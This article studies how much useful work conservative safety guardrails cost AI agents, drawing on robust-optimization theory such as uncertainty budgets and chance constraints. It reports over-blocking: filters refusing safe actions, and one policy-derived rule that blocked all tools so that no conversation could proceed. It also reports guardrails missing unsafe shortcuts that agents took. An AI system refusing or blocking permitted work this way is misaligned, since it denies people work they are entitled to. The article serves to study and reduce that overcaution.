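# Measuring the capability cost of conservative safety constraints on AI agents

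## Safety conditions that forbid more than is dangerous, and how their cost is defined

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems, for example by running commands, sending messages, editing files or spending money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes every such agent as having a goal, a set of constraints and a budget, which can limit tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), waiting time, money or energy. A constraint on actions is a rule about what the agent may do while pursuing its goal. A guardrail is the component that applies the rule by checking each proposed action before the agent takes it, then allowing or rejecting it.

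When an employee asks an office agent to email a contract to a supplier, the agent might attach confidential data that the supplier has no right to see. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) starts from nearly the same example. An ideal guardrail would reject all the harmful emails and no others. Real guardrails also reject some harmless ones, so the agent gets less work done. Researchers measure this lost work in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same guardrail.

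### Passing is enough, failing proves nothing

The true risk of an action a, written R(a), is the probability that it breaks the safety rule. The risk threshold, τ (tau), is the highest risk the company allows. An action counts as safe when R(a) ≤ τ. A safe action can still do harm. If τ is 5%, for example, an email with a 5% chance of leaking something counts as safe.

Nobody can read R(a) off an email, so the guardrail works with an estimate, R'(a). Suppose the estimate is a sound bound: under its stated assumptions it never falls below the true risk, so R'(a) ≥ R(a) for every action. Then

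R'(a) ≤ τ implies R(a) ≤ τ,

since R(a) ≤ R'(a) ≤ τ. The converse fails. An email with a true risk of 3% and an estimated risk of 8% does not pass a 5% test, although it is safe. A test like this is a sufficient safety condition, and it is conservative to the extent that safe actions fail it.

Optimization theorists call this idea a "safe approximation" or "inner approximation". *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) defines it for problems in which the chance of breaking a requirement must stay below some ε. The approximation replaces that chance with a function that is never smaller than it, and requires the function to stay below ε. The decisions that meet this condition are a subset of the permitted ones, so optimizing over them gives a permitted decision, though possibly not the best one.

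A small gap between estimate and truth is enough to matter. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, the agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to a vendor. The probability of a leak comes to 27.2% if the underlying uncertainties are independent of one another, and to 30% in the worst case over every way they might be correlated. A guardrail that assumes nothing about correlation has to use 30%. If the uncertainties really are independent and the company's threshold is 28%, the guardrail blocks a file that the company would have let through. (The example's purpose in the paper is to warn of the opposite mistake, in which a monitor assumes independence and lets out a file that is over the limit.)

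### Why designers accept the gap

The exact safe set is well defined. It is the largest set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "perfect (least-restrictive)" safety filter, which overrides an action only if that action would take the system out of this set. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same maximal safe set to generative AI agents.

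Computing it is much harder. Oh and colleagues note that dynamic programming, the exact method, does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the simulated driving tasks in their experiments have more than 40 observation dimensions. For the office agent, an exact risk calculation delays the email while it runs, and it has to cover every true-or-false combination of the relevant facts, so each additional fact doubles the work.

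Ideally, a safety filter would intervene only when every possible continuation is unsafe. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) approximates this by sampling N continuations and intervening if all of them are unsafe. With N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), an intervention implies, with probability at least 1 − β, that the chance of drawing a safe continuation was at most ε. For ε = 5% and β = 1%, this takes 225 samples. The guarantee limits over-caution only relative to the distribution from which the filter samples. If that distribution rarely includes the safe continuations, the filter will intervene even when a safe one exists.

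A safety filter can also refuse safe actions because it lacks information rather than computing time. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze past a block. Their filters work from a compressed encoding of the camera image and the ball's motion. If the encoding omits the block, a safe push and a dangerous push can give the filter the same input. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar situations and pushes into cells and considered filters that make one decision per cell. They proved that if such a filter accepts no dangerous push in the data, it must refuse at least the share of safe pushes that lie in a cell with a dangerous one. That share was 96–97% for the planner's own encoding and 44–46% for a separate encoding trained on safety labels. The exact figures depend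 on how coarse the cells are, but the planner's encoding had the higher share at each coarseness they tried. An email guardrail that reads only file names would have the same problem.

The rule itself can also be too conservative. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that its gate never excludes an action that satisfies the declared rules and the declared risk ceiling. This result follows directly from how the paper defines the permitted set, and it does not show whether the rules are stricter than the danger requires. For example, a guardrail could enforce a ban on all outside attachments without error and still block every harmless contract.

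### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose the agent has three options for handling the employee's request. The numbers are invented, τ is 5%, and "value" measures only how well an option serves the task.

| Option | Value | True risk | Estimated risk | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole project folder | 100 | 40% | 60% | Block (unsafe) |
| Send the contract with confidential figures redacted | 90 | 3% | 8% | Block (although safe) |
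| Send a summary written from public documents | 75 | 1% | 2% | Allow |

The agent's best performance is 100 without a constraint and 75 with the guardrail. The difference, 25, is the total loss. Any guardrail that kept the company's standard would lose 10 of that, because the best safe option is worth 90. This 10 is the unavoidable cost of safety. The remaining 15 is the cost of conservatism, and a more precise estimate of the redacted contract's risk would recover all of it.

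In general, with V for the best attainable value over a set of actions:

V(all) − V(passing) = [V(all) − V(safe)] + [V(safe) − V(passing)].

If every action that passes the test is safe, neither bracket can be negative, because each set of options is contained in the previous one. The second bracket can be negative if the test lets unsafe actions through. A guardrail that wrongly allowed the project folder would show no loss.

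Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained behind a perfect filter reaches, in the limit, the same return as the best policy that never breaks safety, and they conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". Because their benchmark is the best safe policy, the theorem removes the avoidable cost (the 15) but leaves the unavoidable cost (the 10). In their two simulated driving tasks, agents trained behind approximate filters did as well as or better than an agent trained without one, which suggests that the unavoidable cost was also small there. However, the unfiltered agent's episodes ended at its first violation, so it also had a reason to learn safe behaviour.

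Many measurements give only the total loss of capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" of safety training as a model's score on general tests before the training minus its score afterwards. A tax of 25 could be entirely unavoidable or entirely waste. Separating the two requires knowing which of the forbidden actions were safe. An experimenter can check this by running the forbidden actions in a simulator, but can rarely do so in an office.

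V refers to the *best* attainable performance, while experiments observe a particular agent. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a controller unaware of its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides. Part of a measured loss may therefore arise because the agent has not adapted to its constraint, and further training might remove that part without changing the constraint.

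### Blocked actions and lost performance

A guardrail can err by rejecting a safe action (over-blocking, or a false positive) or by accepting an unsafe one (a missed violation, or a false negative). A sound bound rules out missed violations as long as its assumptions hold. Guardrails that learn from data usually make both errors, and tuning them to reduce one increases the other. When Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filter on the planner's encoding to accept 20% of dangerous pushes, it rejected 4% of the safe ones. It rejected 30% of safe pushes when the acceptance rate for dangerous ones was set to 2%, and 67% when it was set to 0.2%. In *Parallax* (2026), one guardrail for software agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at maximum security.

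The cost of conservatism depends on what the agent can do instead, which the over-blocking rate does not measure. In the table above, the guardrail blocks one of two safe options, so the over-blocking rate is 50% whatever the public summary is worth. But the cost would be 1 if the summary were worth 89, and 85 if it were worth 5.

In the maze experiment, a reference filter with access to the full state of the simulation refused 26% of safe pushes, and the planner reached 74% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% with no filter. With a filter on the planner's encoding, 30% of safe pushes were refused and the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals. The four-point difference in refusals can hardly explain the 35-point difference in goals reached. Part of the reason is that Mootz and colleagues counted refusals on logged random pushes, whereas success depends on the pushes the planner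 proposes. In use, the filter on the planner's encoding left the ball stranded, with neither a goal nor a collision, in 61% of the 109 episodes that had a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the reference filter.

The effect of a wrongful block also depends on whether the agent can replan afterwards. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. Some of the guardrails end the episode when they block, and others send the agent back to make a new plan. The agent completed 64.8% of the tasks without a guardrail. It completed 63.8% with a guardrail that wrongly intercepted 3.4% of the instructions, 53.0% with one that intercepted 21.7%, and 11.3% with one that intercepted 91%. The 53.0% figure is close to the result expected if every block ended the task (78.3% of 64.8%, or about 51%).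 The guardrail with the 91% rate allows replanning, and the agent must have finished some of the tasks it interrupted, because 11.3% were completed and only 9% escaped interception.

At the other extreme, a single wrong block can stop an agent from completing any task. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for customer-service agents. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. Yu and colleagues added an automatic check that catches such rules before deployment.

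Missed violations also distort measures of capability cost, because unsafe shortcuts often complete the task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 desktop tasks, each with a safe route and a tempting unsafe one. Without a guardrail, the agent finished all 45 but broke a safety condition in 17. With a guardrail that explains each rejection and allows up to two further attempts before ending the task, it finished 43, 15 of them unsafely. The guardrail therefore had a capability cost of two tasks when measured by completion, but none when measured by safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without breaking any safety condition. That rate stayed at 62.2% because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted one run that had succeeded safely without it.

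### Units of cost and the safety-performance frontier

Researchers most often measure lost capability by task success. For agents that face attackers, they usually report benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. On a set of simulated banking tasks, the rules of Yu and colleagues lowered benign utility from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the uncertainty interval for the change includes zero. Studies of simulated robots and vehicles often report reward instead, the running score the agent learns to maximize.

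Wang and colleagues measure added time by dividing the duration of a guarded episode by that of an unguarded one, and the ratios for their guardrails range from 0.96 to 4.45. A ratio below one does not show that a guardrail speeds up the work, because blocked episodes end early. Researchers measure computation separately, in tokens or model calls. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival design that uses a language model to check actions, it made 347 extra calls over 250 airline conversations and lengthened them by 74% on average. Their own rules need no model calls while the agent is running.

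Human attention is the easiest cost of a safety constraint to leave out. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a guardrail that never blocks a harmless action outright, and instead issues a warning or asks for human review in doubtful cases. In a replay of 45,000 actions, it blocked no harmless ones. But a count of blocks leaves out the effort of reviewing the doubtful cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests cause fatigue and undermine the point of an autonomous agent.

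A capability cost, whatever its unit, means little without the level of safety achieved in return. The safety-performance frontier is the curve of the best performance attainable at each level of safety. *MultiRisk* (2025) plots empirical curves like this for language models, with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other. Changing a threshold moves a system along its curve. In robust optimization, the uncertainty budget plays the same role by limiting how many uncertain quantities the planner assumes will go wrong at once. A better estimate of risk can shift the whole curve. In the maze, when Mootz and colleagues allowed 2% of dangerous pushes through, the filter on the safety-trained encoding refused 16% of safe pushes, about half as many as the filter on the planner's encoding. At a 20% allowance, the two filters refused nearly the same share of safe pushes, so the better encoding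 helped only when the standard was strict.

*ConDR* (2026) makes the same comparison for filters in collision-avoidance simulations. Raising the older filters' threshold after training made them as safe as the new filter, but they then intervened more often. A system can also be well below its frontier without the safety figures showing it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tests a gate for agents that act on stored memories. The gate let through no measured harm across a range of settings, but the share of actions it allowed fell from 46.5% at one end of that range to zero at the other.

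## The price of robustness in linear optimization

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions with uncertain data. Its researchers have worked since the 1970s on what a cautious constraint costs, and their sharpest answers concern linear programs. A linear program chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ to maximize a total value c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, subject to constraints such as

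a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

Suppose an office agent buys 200 different items from a fixed budget. Then xⱼ is the quantity of item j, aⱼ is its price and b is the budget. The agent knows the prices only roughly when it plans. A plan that treats the expected prices as exact is the "nominal" solution. It often spends the whole budget, so a small rise in prices puts it over budget.

This fragility is common in practice. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, and added random errors of 0.01% to the coefficients that looked like rounded measurements. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than half of its limit. In the problem PILOT4, the worst errors of this size produced a 450% violation of one constraint.

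The remedy is to hold something back:

expected spending + reserve ≤ b.

The methods below differ in how they set the reserve. If the reserve covers every error in some set, passing the test guarantees safety for all data in that set. The price of robustness is the value the agent gives up because it cannot spend the reserve. For simplicity, suppose the agent buys one unit of each item and each price can be up to $1 above or below its expected value.

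### Full protection and ellipsoids

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required a plan to stay valid for every value that the uncertain data could take. In his model this amounts to setting every coefficient to its worst value. With âⱼ for the largest possible error in aⱼ, the reserve is

â₁|x₁| + … + âₙ|xₙ|,

which is $200 in the example. The problem stays linear and needs no probabilities. But if each price is equally likely to end up $1 high or $1 low, independently of the others, the agent needs the whole $200 about once in 10⁶⁰ cases. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this kind of protection "extremely conservative", because the coefficients of a constraint usually cannot all be at their worst together.

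Their alternative is an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, which allows one error to be large only if the others are small. The reserve becomes

Ω √(â₁²x₁² + … + âₙ²xₙ²),

where Ω (omega) is a safety parameter that the planner chooses. In their survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2011), Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis give the matching guarantee. If the errors are independent, average to zero and stay within their ranges, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). To keep that below 1%, Ω must be 3.03, and the agent's reserve is 3.03 × √200, or $42.90. Independent errors largely cancel, which is why the reserve grows with the square root of the number of items.

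Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the two reserves on the design of a 40-ring antenna meant to keep reception from unwanted directions low. Without errors, the nominal design's unwanted signal was 0.018, relative to a target of about 1 in the wanted direction. Random errors of 0.1% in the ring settings raised that figure to between 97 and 536, which made the design useless. The unwanted signal was 0.110 for the fully protected design and 0.065 for the ellipsoidal design, and errors of 0.1% barely changed either figure. At errors of 2%, twenty times what both designs were built for, the fully protected design still met every constraint in a sample of 100, while the ellipsoidal design missed one by 0.009. For the errors the designers expected, full protection had no advantage over the ellipsoidal design, and its unwanted signal was about 70% higher.

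The ellipsoid's square root turns a linear program into a conic quadratic program, which is solvable but harder, especially when the quantities must be whole numbers.

### The uncertainty budget Γ

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001; final version 2004) keeps the problem linear without requiring full protection. It gives each constraint an uncertainty budget Γ (gamma), between zero and n, the number of uncertain coefficients in that constraint. The plan must satisfy the constraint even if any Γ of those coefficients take their worst values while the others keep their expected ones. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting Γ = n gives Soyster's.

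Call âⱼ|xⱼ| the plan's exposure to coefficient j. The required reserve, which Bertsimas and Sim call the protection function, is the sum of the Γ largest exposures:

β(x, Γ) = max { Σ âⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ : Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ, 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 }.

Coefficient j reaches a fraction zⱼ of its worst error. If Γ is not a whole number, one coefficient reaches only part of its worst error. With exposures of 10, 6, 3 and 1 and a budget Γ of 2.5, the reserve is 10 + 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 17.5.

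A maximum inside a constraint is awkward, since the worst coefficients depend on the plan and the plan depends on the reserve. Linear programming duality removes the difficulty. Every linear maximization has a partner minimization with the same optimal value, and here the partner is

min { Γz + Σ pⱼ : z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ|, z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0 }.

In the example, z = 3 and the pⱼ are 7, 3, 0 and 0, which again gives 7.5 + 10 = 17.5. Any permitted z and pⱼ give a total at least as large as the true reserve, so if the total fits within the limit, the reserve does too. The planner can therefore replace the maximum in the constraint with Γz + Σ pⱼ and let the optimizer choose z and the pⱼ along with the plan. The enlarged problem is linear.

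The method also works for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a road in a route. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis note that when only the costs in the objective are uncertain, a planner can solve the robust version by solving at most n + 1 ordinary versions of the same problem.

### How much safety a given Γ buys

A plan with budget Γ is certain to hold if no more than Γ coefficients deviate. Usually many more deviate, but by less than the maximum and in both directions. Bertsimas and Sim assumed that the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and bounded by âⱼ. Under these assumptions the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

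exp(−Γ²/2n).

For the agent's 200 items and a violation limit of 1%, Γ is 42.9 and the reserve is $42.90, the same reserve as for the ellipsoid.

Bertsimas and Sim also proved a tighter bound based on the binomial distribution. With ν = (Γ + n)/2, and μ for the fractional part of ν, it is

B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [ (1 − μ) C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + Σ C(n, l) ], summed over l from ⌊ν⌋ + 1 to n,

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l items out of n. When ν is a whole number, this is the chance that heads outnumber tails by at least Γ in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n it is close to the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. The binomial bound needs only Γ = 33.9 for the agent's 200 items. An agent that relies on the exponential bound holds back $9 more, with no change in the facts and no gain in the safety it was asked for. That $9 is a pure cost of conservatism, and better mathematics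 removes it.

The table gives the Γ that each bound requires for a violation limit of 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ, exponential bound | Γ, binomial bound | Share of full protection (binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (full) | 5 (full) | 100% |
| 29 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 47% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105.0 | 5% |

The saving over full protection is large only when many independent things can go wrong. With five uncertain coefficients there is no saving, because the probability that all five errors go the wrong way can be as high as 1/32, or 3.1%, which is already over the limit.

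The exponential bound is still used because it is simple. *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026), for example, quotes it as the way to choose Γ so that jobs are unlikely to finish late.

Even the binomial bound is conservative for most error distributions, because it has to cover the case in which every price ends up exactly $1 high or $1 low. If the errors are spread evenly between those extremes, a reserve of about $19 keeps the agent within budget 99% of the time. The agent reserves the remaining $15 of the $33.90 because it knows only that the errors are symmetric and bounded.

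### What protection cost in three problems

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. There were 200 items, and each weight could be off by 10%. The best selection was worth 5,592 when the weights were treated as exact and 5,283 with full protection against errors, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget that held the bound on the probability of exceeding the weight limit to 0.57%, the loss was 1.54%, about a quarter of the loss under full protection.

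Even full protection caused only a moderate loss. If every weight can be 10% higher, full protection is equivalent to cutting the weight limit by 9%, and the planner can meet the lower limit by leaving out the least valuable items. A planner with a few large, indispensable items would have lost much more.

In their portfolio problem, an investor divides money among 150 stocks, and the stocks with higher expected returns can also fall further. Over one range of protection budgets, more protection left the expected return unchanged, but then the return dropped suddenly. A small example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Ten stocks each have an expected return of 10% and can each fall short of it by 20 points, while cash returns 4%. An even split among the stocks loses 2 points for each one that falls short, so it guarantees a return of 10 − 2Γ percent if at most Γ of them do. While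 Γ is below 3, this guarantee beats cash, and raising Γ lowers the guarantee without changing the portfolio or its expected return. Just above 3, the best robust portfolio is all cash, and the expected return falls from 10% to 4%. A designer who tightened the constraint in small steps and saw no loss could easily conclude that the next step would cause none either.

In PILOT4, by contrast, the robust solutions lost about 7% of the objective at almost any budget. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so according to the table, a 1% limit already requires protection against nearly half of them. Because the protection function counts the largest exposures first, half of the coefficients can account for most of the full reserve.

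The wider NETLIB study is consistent with this. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) reports that full protection and ellipsoidal protection gave fairly similar results on the fragile problems. With either method, protecting these problems against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call it surprising that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality". The finding depends on the errors being small, a condition they state in their later survey.

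The smallest performance loss from robustness in that survey was in the design of a truss, a framework of elastic bars. Each design's score measures how far it gave way under load, relative to the nominal design under the intended load. The robust design scored 1.002 under that load, 0.2% worse than the nominal design's 1.000. With small stray forces of up to a tenth of the main load also allowed, the nominal design's worst score was above 3,360 and the robust design's was 1.003. The price of robustness was low here because a design almost as good as the nominal one happened to be far safer. That price depends on whether such an alternative exists, much as the capability lost by blocking an email depends on what else the agent could send.

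These prices of robustness measure different things. In the knapsack, the uncertainty affects only the constraint, so the price is the loss in value. In many applications, the uncertain quantities are prices in the objective. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) defines the price of robustness for electricity purchasing as (Z(Γ) − Z(0))/Z(0), where Z(Γ) is the lowest total cost at budget Γ. Z(Γ) can rise because the planner buys differently, or merely because the model assumes worse prices for the same purchases. *A Cost-Optimization Model for EV Charging Stations Utilizing Solar Energy* (2025) reports the cost at expected prices and the worst-case cost separately. Raising Γ from 0 to 30 increased the first by 4.64% and cut the second by about 14%. The 4.64% increase is the figure that corresponds to lost performance.

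### The marginal price of protection

A designer who is considering a slightly larger Γ need not solve the whole problem again. Theorem 4 in Bertsimas and Sim's paper gives the rate at which the best attainable value changes with the budget of constraint i:

∂(value)/∂Γᵢ = −zᵢ qᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the optimal value of the variable z in the dual form of the protection function. It measures how much the reserve grows when Γᵢ rises by one. In the example with exposures of 10, 6, 3 and 1 and a budget of 2.5, zᵢ is 3 because the budget only partly covers the third-largest exposure. The other factor, qᵢ, is the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the value the plan would gain from one more unit of room under the limit. If an extra dollar of spending is worth 2, then extra protection lowers the plan's value by 3 × 2 = 6 per unit of Γ.

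The optimizer computes both numbers as part of the solution, so finding the marginal price takes no extra work. For an agent with several limits, it also identifies the ones that would worsen the objective most if tightened. If the agent never comes near its spending limit, the shadow price of that limit is zero, and tightening it slightly does not worsen the objective.

The formula holds for small changes when the original problem and its dual each have a unique optimum. It cannot predict jumps like the one in the portfolio, where the plan changes. It also does not apply directly to the knapsack, where the planner must take an item whole or leave it.

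The marginal price is also measured per unit of Γ, while designers care about the probability of a violation. For the agent with 200 items, raising Γ from 33.9 to 34.9 lowers the binomial bound from 1% to about 0.84%. At Γ = 60 the bound is already below 0.002%, so another unit can remove almost no risk, yet the marginal price may be nearly as high as before. Whether an increase in Γ is worthwhile then depends on how much harm a violation does, which is a question about how strict the constraint should be.

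### When errors share a cause

The probability bounds depend on the errors being independent, symmetric and bounded, and these assumptions matter most where the savings are largest. Suppose the agent's 200 items come from only five suppliers, with 40 items each, and each supplier raises or lowers all its prices together by $1. An agent that treats the 200 prices as independent still keeps $33.90 in reserve and expects to overspend at most 1% of the time. But half the time, three or more suppliers raise their prices, and the agent's costs exceed the plan by at least $40, which is more than the reserve.

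Bertsimas and Sim handle this case by writing each coefficient's error as a sum of effects from common sources:

error in aⱼ = Σ gₖⱼηₖ,

where ηₖ is the state of source k, between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ is the effect of that source on coefficient j. The sources are independent of one another, although the coefficients are not. Γ then limits how many sources go wrong, and the exposure to source k is |Σ gₖⱼxⱼ|, added up over all items that the source affects. The same bounds hold with n as the number of sources. For the agent with five suppliers, n is 5, and the table shows that only full protection meets a 1% limit. Its reserve must be the full $200, six times that of the agent with 200 independent prices.

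The correlated model can also lower the reserve. Effects of opposite sign cancel inside |Σ gₖⱼxⱼ|, so the agent can reduce its exposure to a source by buying items that the source affects in opposite directions.

Many of the ways an AI agent can fail probably have shared causes. Two hundred tool calls may all rely on the same misread instruction or outdated file. In that case the number of calls is irrelevant to the choice of Γ, and a budget set as a small share of the calls gives little protection.

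Asymmetric errors do less damage to the theory. An example is the risk from an email that has a 3% chance of leaking a secret and otherwise does no harm. The exponential bound still holds for such errors as long as the estimates are right on average and the errors stay within their ranges, but the binomial bound relies on symmetry. Biased estimates are more dangerous. If each of the 200 prices has a 60% chance of ending up $1 above its estimate and a 40% chance of ending up $1 below, the overrun averages 20 cents per item, or $40 in total, and the agent with $33.90 in reserve overspends 69% of the time. If an error can exceed its supposed maximum, even Soyster's full reserve no longer guarantees that the agent stays within budget.

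A planner who makes weaker assumptions about the errors needs a larger reserve. According to Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, if only the means and covariances of the coefficients are known, a reserve of Δ standard deviations keeps the failure probability to at most 1/(1 + Δ²). A 1% limit then requires 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 3.03 under the bound exp(−Ω²/2) for normally distributed errors. Not knowing the shape of the distribution thus more than triples the reserve. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) derives guarantees for errors that may depend on one another, provided that very large errors are rare enough. It also gives significantly tighter bounds that a planner can compute after solving the problem. These can use the chosen plan's actual exposures, whereas the bounds in the table have to hold for every possible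 plan.

The theory also takes the ranges âⱼ as given. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that, after more than 20 years of research, it is still "largely unknown" how to build budgeted sets from data in a principled way. Their method looks for a budgeted set that resembles a list of observed cost vectors. They compute the factor α by which the observations must grow to cover the budgeted set, and the factor β by which the budgeted set must grow to cover the observations. A plan that is optimal for the budgeted set then has a worst-case cost over the observations of at most αβ times the lowest possible. In their illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst-case cost is at most 56% above the lowest possible. Computing α is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but their heuristics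 quickly found sets with guarantees close to the best possible.

*From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) shows that a more accurate predictive model needs a smaller uncertainty set for the same probability of violation. An agent that forecasts prices to within 50 cents can halve its reserve without changing the safety standard.

Part of the price of robustness comes from having to choose a plan before the data are known. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small linear program in which two uncertain coefficients always add up to 2. A planner who learns the coefficients first can always satisfy the constraints, but no plan chosen beforehand satisfies them for all possible values. This is one reason uncertainty budgets work differently when decisions are made in sequence.

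### Chance constraints and their safe approximations

Γ and Ω are both indirect ways to meet a requirement that planners could in principle state directly:

Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α.

Here x is the plan, ξ (xi) is the uncertain data, F is how far the plan exceeds its limit, and α is the highest acceptable probability of failure. Optimization researchers call this a chance constraint. It defines the exact set of safe plans, with α serving as the risk threshold τ.

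Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, explain why this set is hard to use. Often the only way to check a plan is to simulate it many times, and a small α requires a very large number of simulations. The set can also contain two plans whose mixture is unsafe, so an optimizer can get stuck far from the best plan. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore look for conditions that guarantee a plan is safe, are easy to check, and are convex, meaning that any mixture of two plans that pass also passes.

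Their construction starts from a function ψ (psi) that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above zero. If the plan breaks its limit, F is positive and ψ(F/t) is greater than 1 for any positive number t. The average of ψ(F/t) is therefore at least the probability of a violation:

Prob{F > 0} ≤ E[ψ(F/t)].

If the right-hand side is at most α for some t, the plan is safe. Each ψ gives a sufficient condition for safety, and a smaller ψ makes the condition less conservative.

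The tightest choice is ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0), which leads to a condition on the conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst α share of cases. Suppose a plan stays $1 under the limit in 97% of cases and exceeds it by $10 in the other 3%. With α = 5%, it satisfies the chance constraint. But the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% that are $10 over and another 2% that are $1 under. They average $5.60 over the limit, so the plan fails the conditional value at risk test. A designer who cares about the size of an overrun as well as its probability might still prefer this stricter test.

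This average can be hard to compute even for simple problems. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore also use ψ(z) = eᶻ, which gives the Bernstein approximation. It is looser, but when the errors are independent and enter linearly, the average of the exponential is a product of one factor per error, and each factor is easy to calculate. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoidal reserve is a cruder version of the same idea, since it uses only the range of each error.

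Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the approximation on a simulated investor who divides $1 among cash and 64 risky assets. The investor wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with 95% probability.

| Method | Profit per $1 | Observed risk of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Expected returns treated as certain | 0.0950 | not reported |
| Upper bound on the exact optimum | 0.0799 | not applicable |
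| Bernstein approximation, tuned | 0.0689 | 4.3% |
| Bernstein approximation | 0.0586 | 0.2% |
| Full protection | 0 | not applicable |

The standard allowed a 5% risk, but the Bernstein portfolio had an actual risk of only 0.2%. To tune it, Nemirovski and Shapiro set the permitted risk in the formula to 30%, then confirmed with 10,000 simulations that the actual risk stayed within 5%. The fully protected portfolio was all cash, because no risky portfolio guarantees a profit.

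Unlike the knapsack result, these figures allow a rough split between the unavoidable cost of safety and the cost of conservatism. The exact optimum is between 0.0689, which a portfolio that met the standard achieved, and the upper bound of 0.0799. The unavoidable cost, measured from the nominal 0.0950, is therefore between 0.0151 and 0.0261. The untuned Bernstein portfolio lost 0.0364, so its cost of conservatism is between 0.0103 and 0.0213, or 28% to 59% of the loss. Tuning recovered at least 0.0103 of it. However, the tuned portfolio's safety was established by simulation from a known distribution instead of a proof, and the number of simulations needed becomes unrealistic for very small values of α.

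Conservatism can also be measured by how much the errors would have to grow before the rejected plans became unsafe. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use this measure for approximations of robust problems that are too hard to solve exactly. An approximation has a conservativeness of at most 2, for example, if doubling the errors would make every plan it wrongly rejects unsafe. For certain quadratic problems in which each error has its own separate range, they cite a proof that the factor is at most π/2, so any rejected plan would become unsafe if the errors were about 57% larger. They regard a small constant factor as acceptable because planners seldom know the size of the errors that precisely. The measure does not show how much value the rejected plans would have had, so it can complement the price of robustness but not replace it.

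Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis compared robust methods with the exact chance constraint on a portfolio problem small enough to solve both ways, with ten assets and 300 months of past returns. Computing eight exact solutions took 5.2 hours, while computing 600 robust ones took under ten minutes. At the same expected return, the exact portfolios lowered the probability of a loss by at most two to three percentage points compared with ellipsoidal ones. Portfolios based on Γ were noticeably more conservative.

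They then changed every past return by a random amount of up to 2% and evaluated the same portfolios again. At each return level, at least one of the robust methods now did better than the exact solution, and the Γ portfolios hardly changed. This was a single random trial, though they describe the result as typical. The extra caution of the Γ portfolios had only made them perform worse on the original data, but some of it protected them when the data were slightly wrong.

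## Uncertainty budgets and safe sets when decisions follow one another

The uncertainty budget Γ protects a plan chosen once, but an agent acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action. This lets it react to trouble, though an early action can also leave it with no safe option later.

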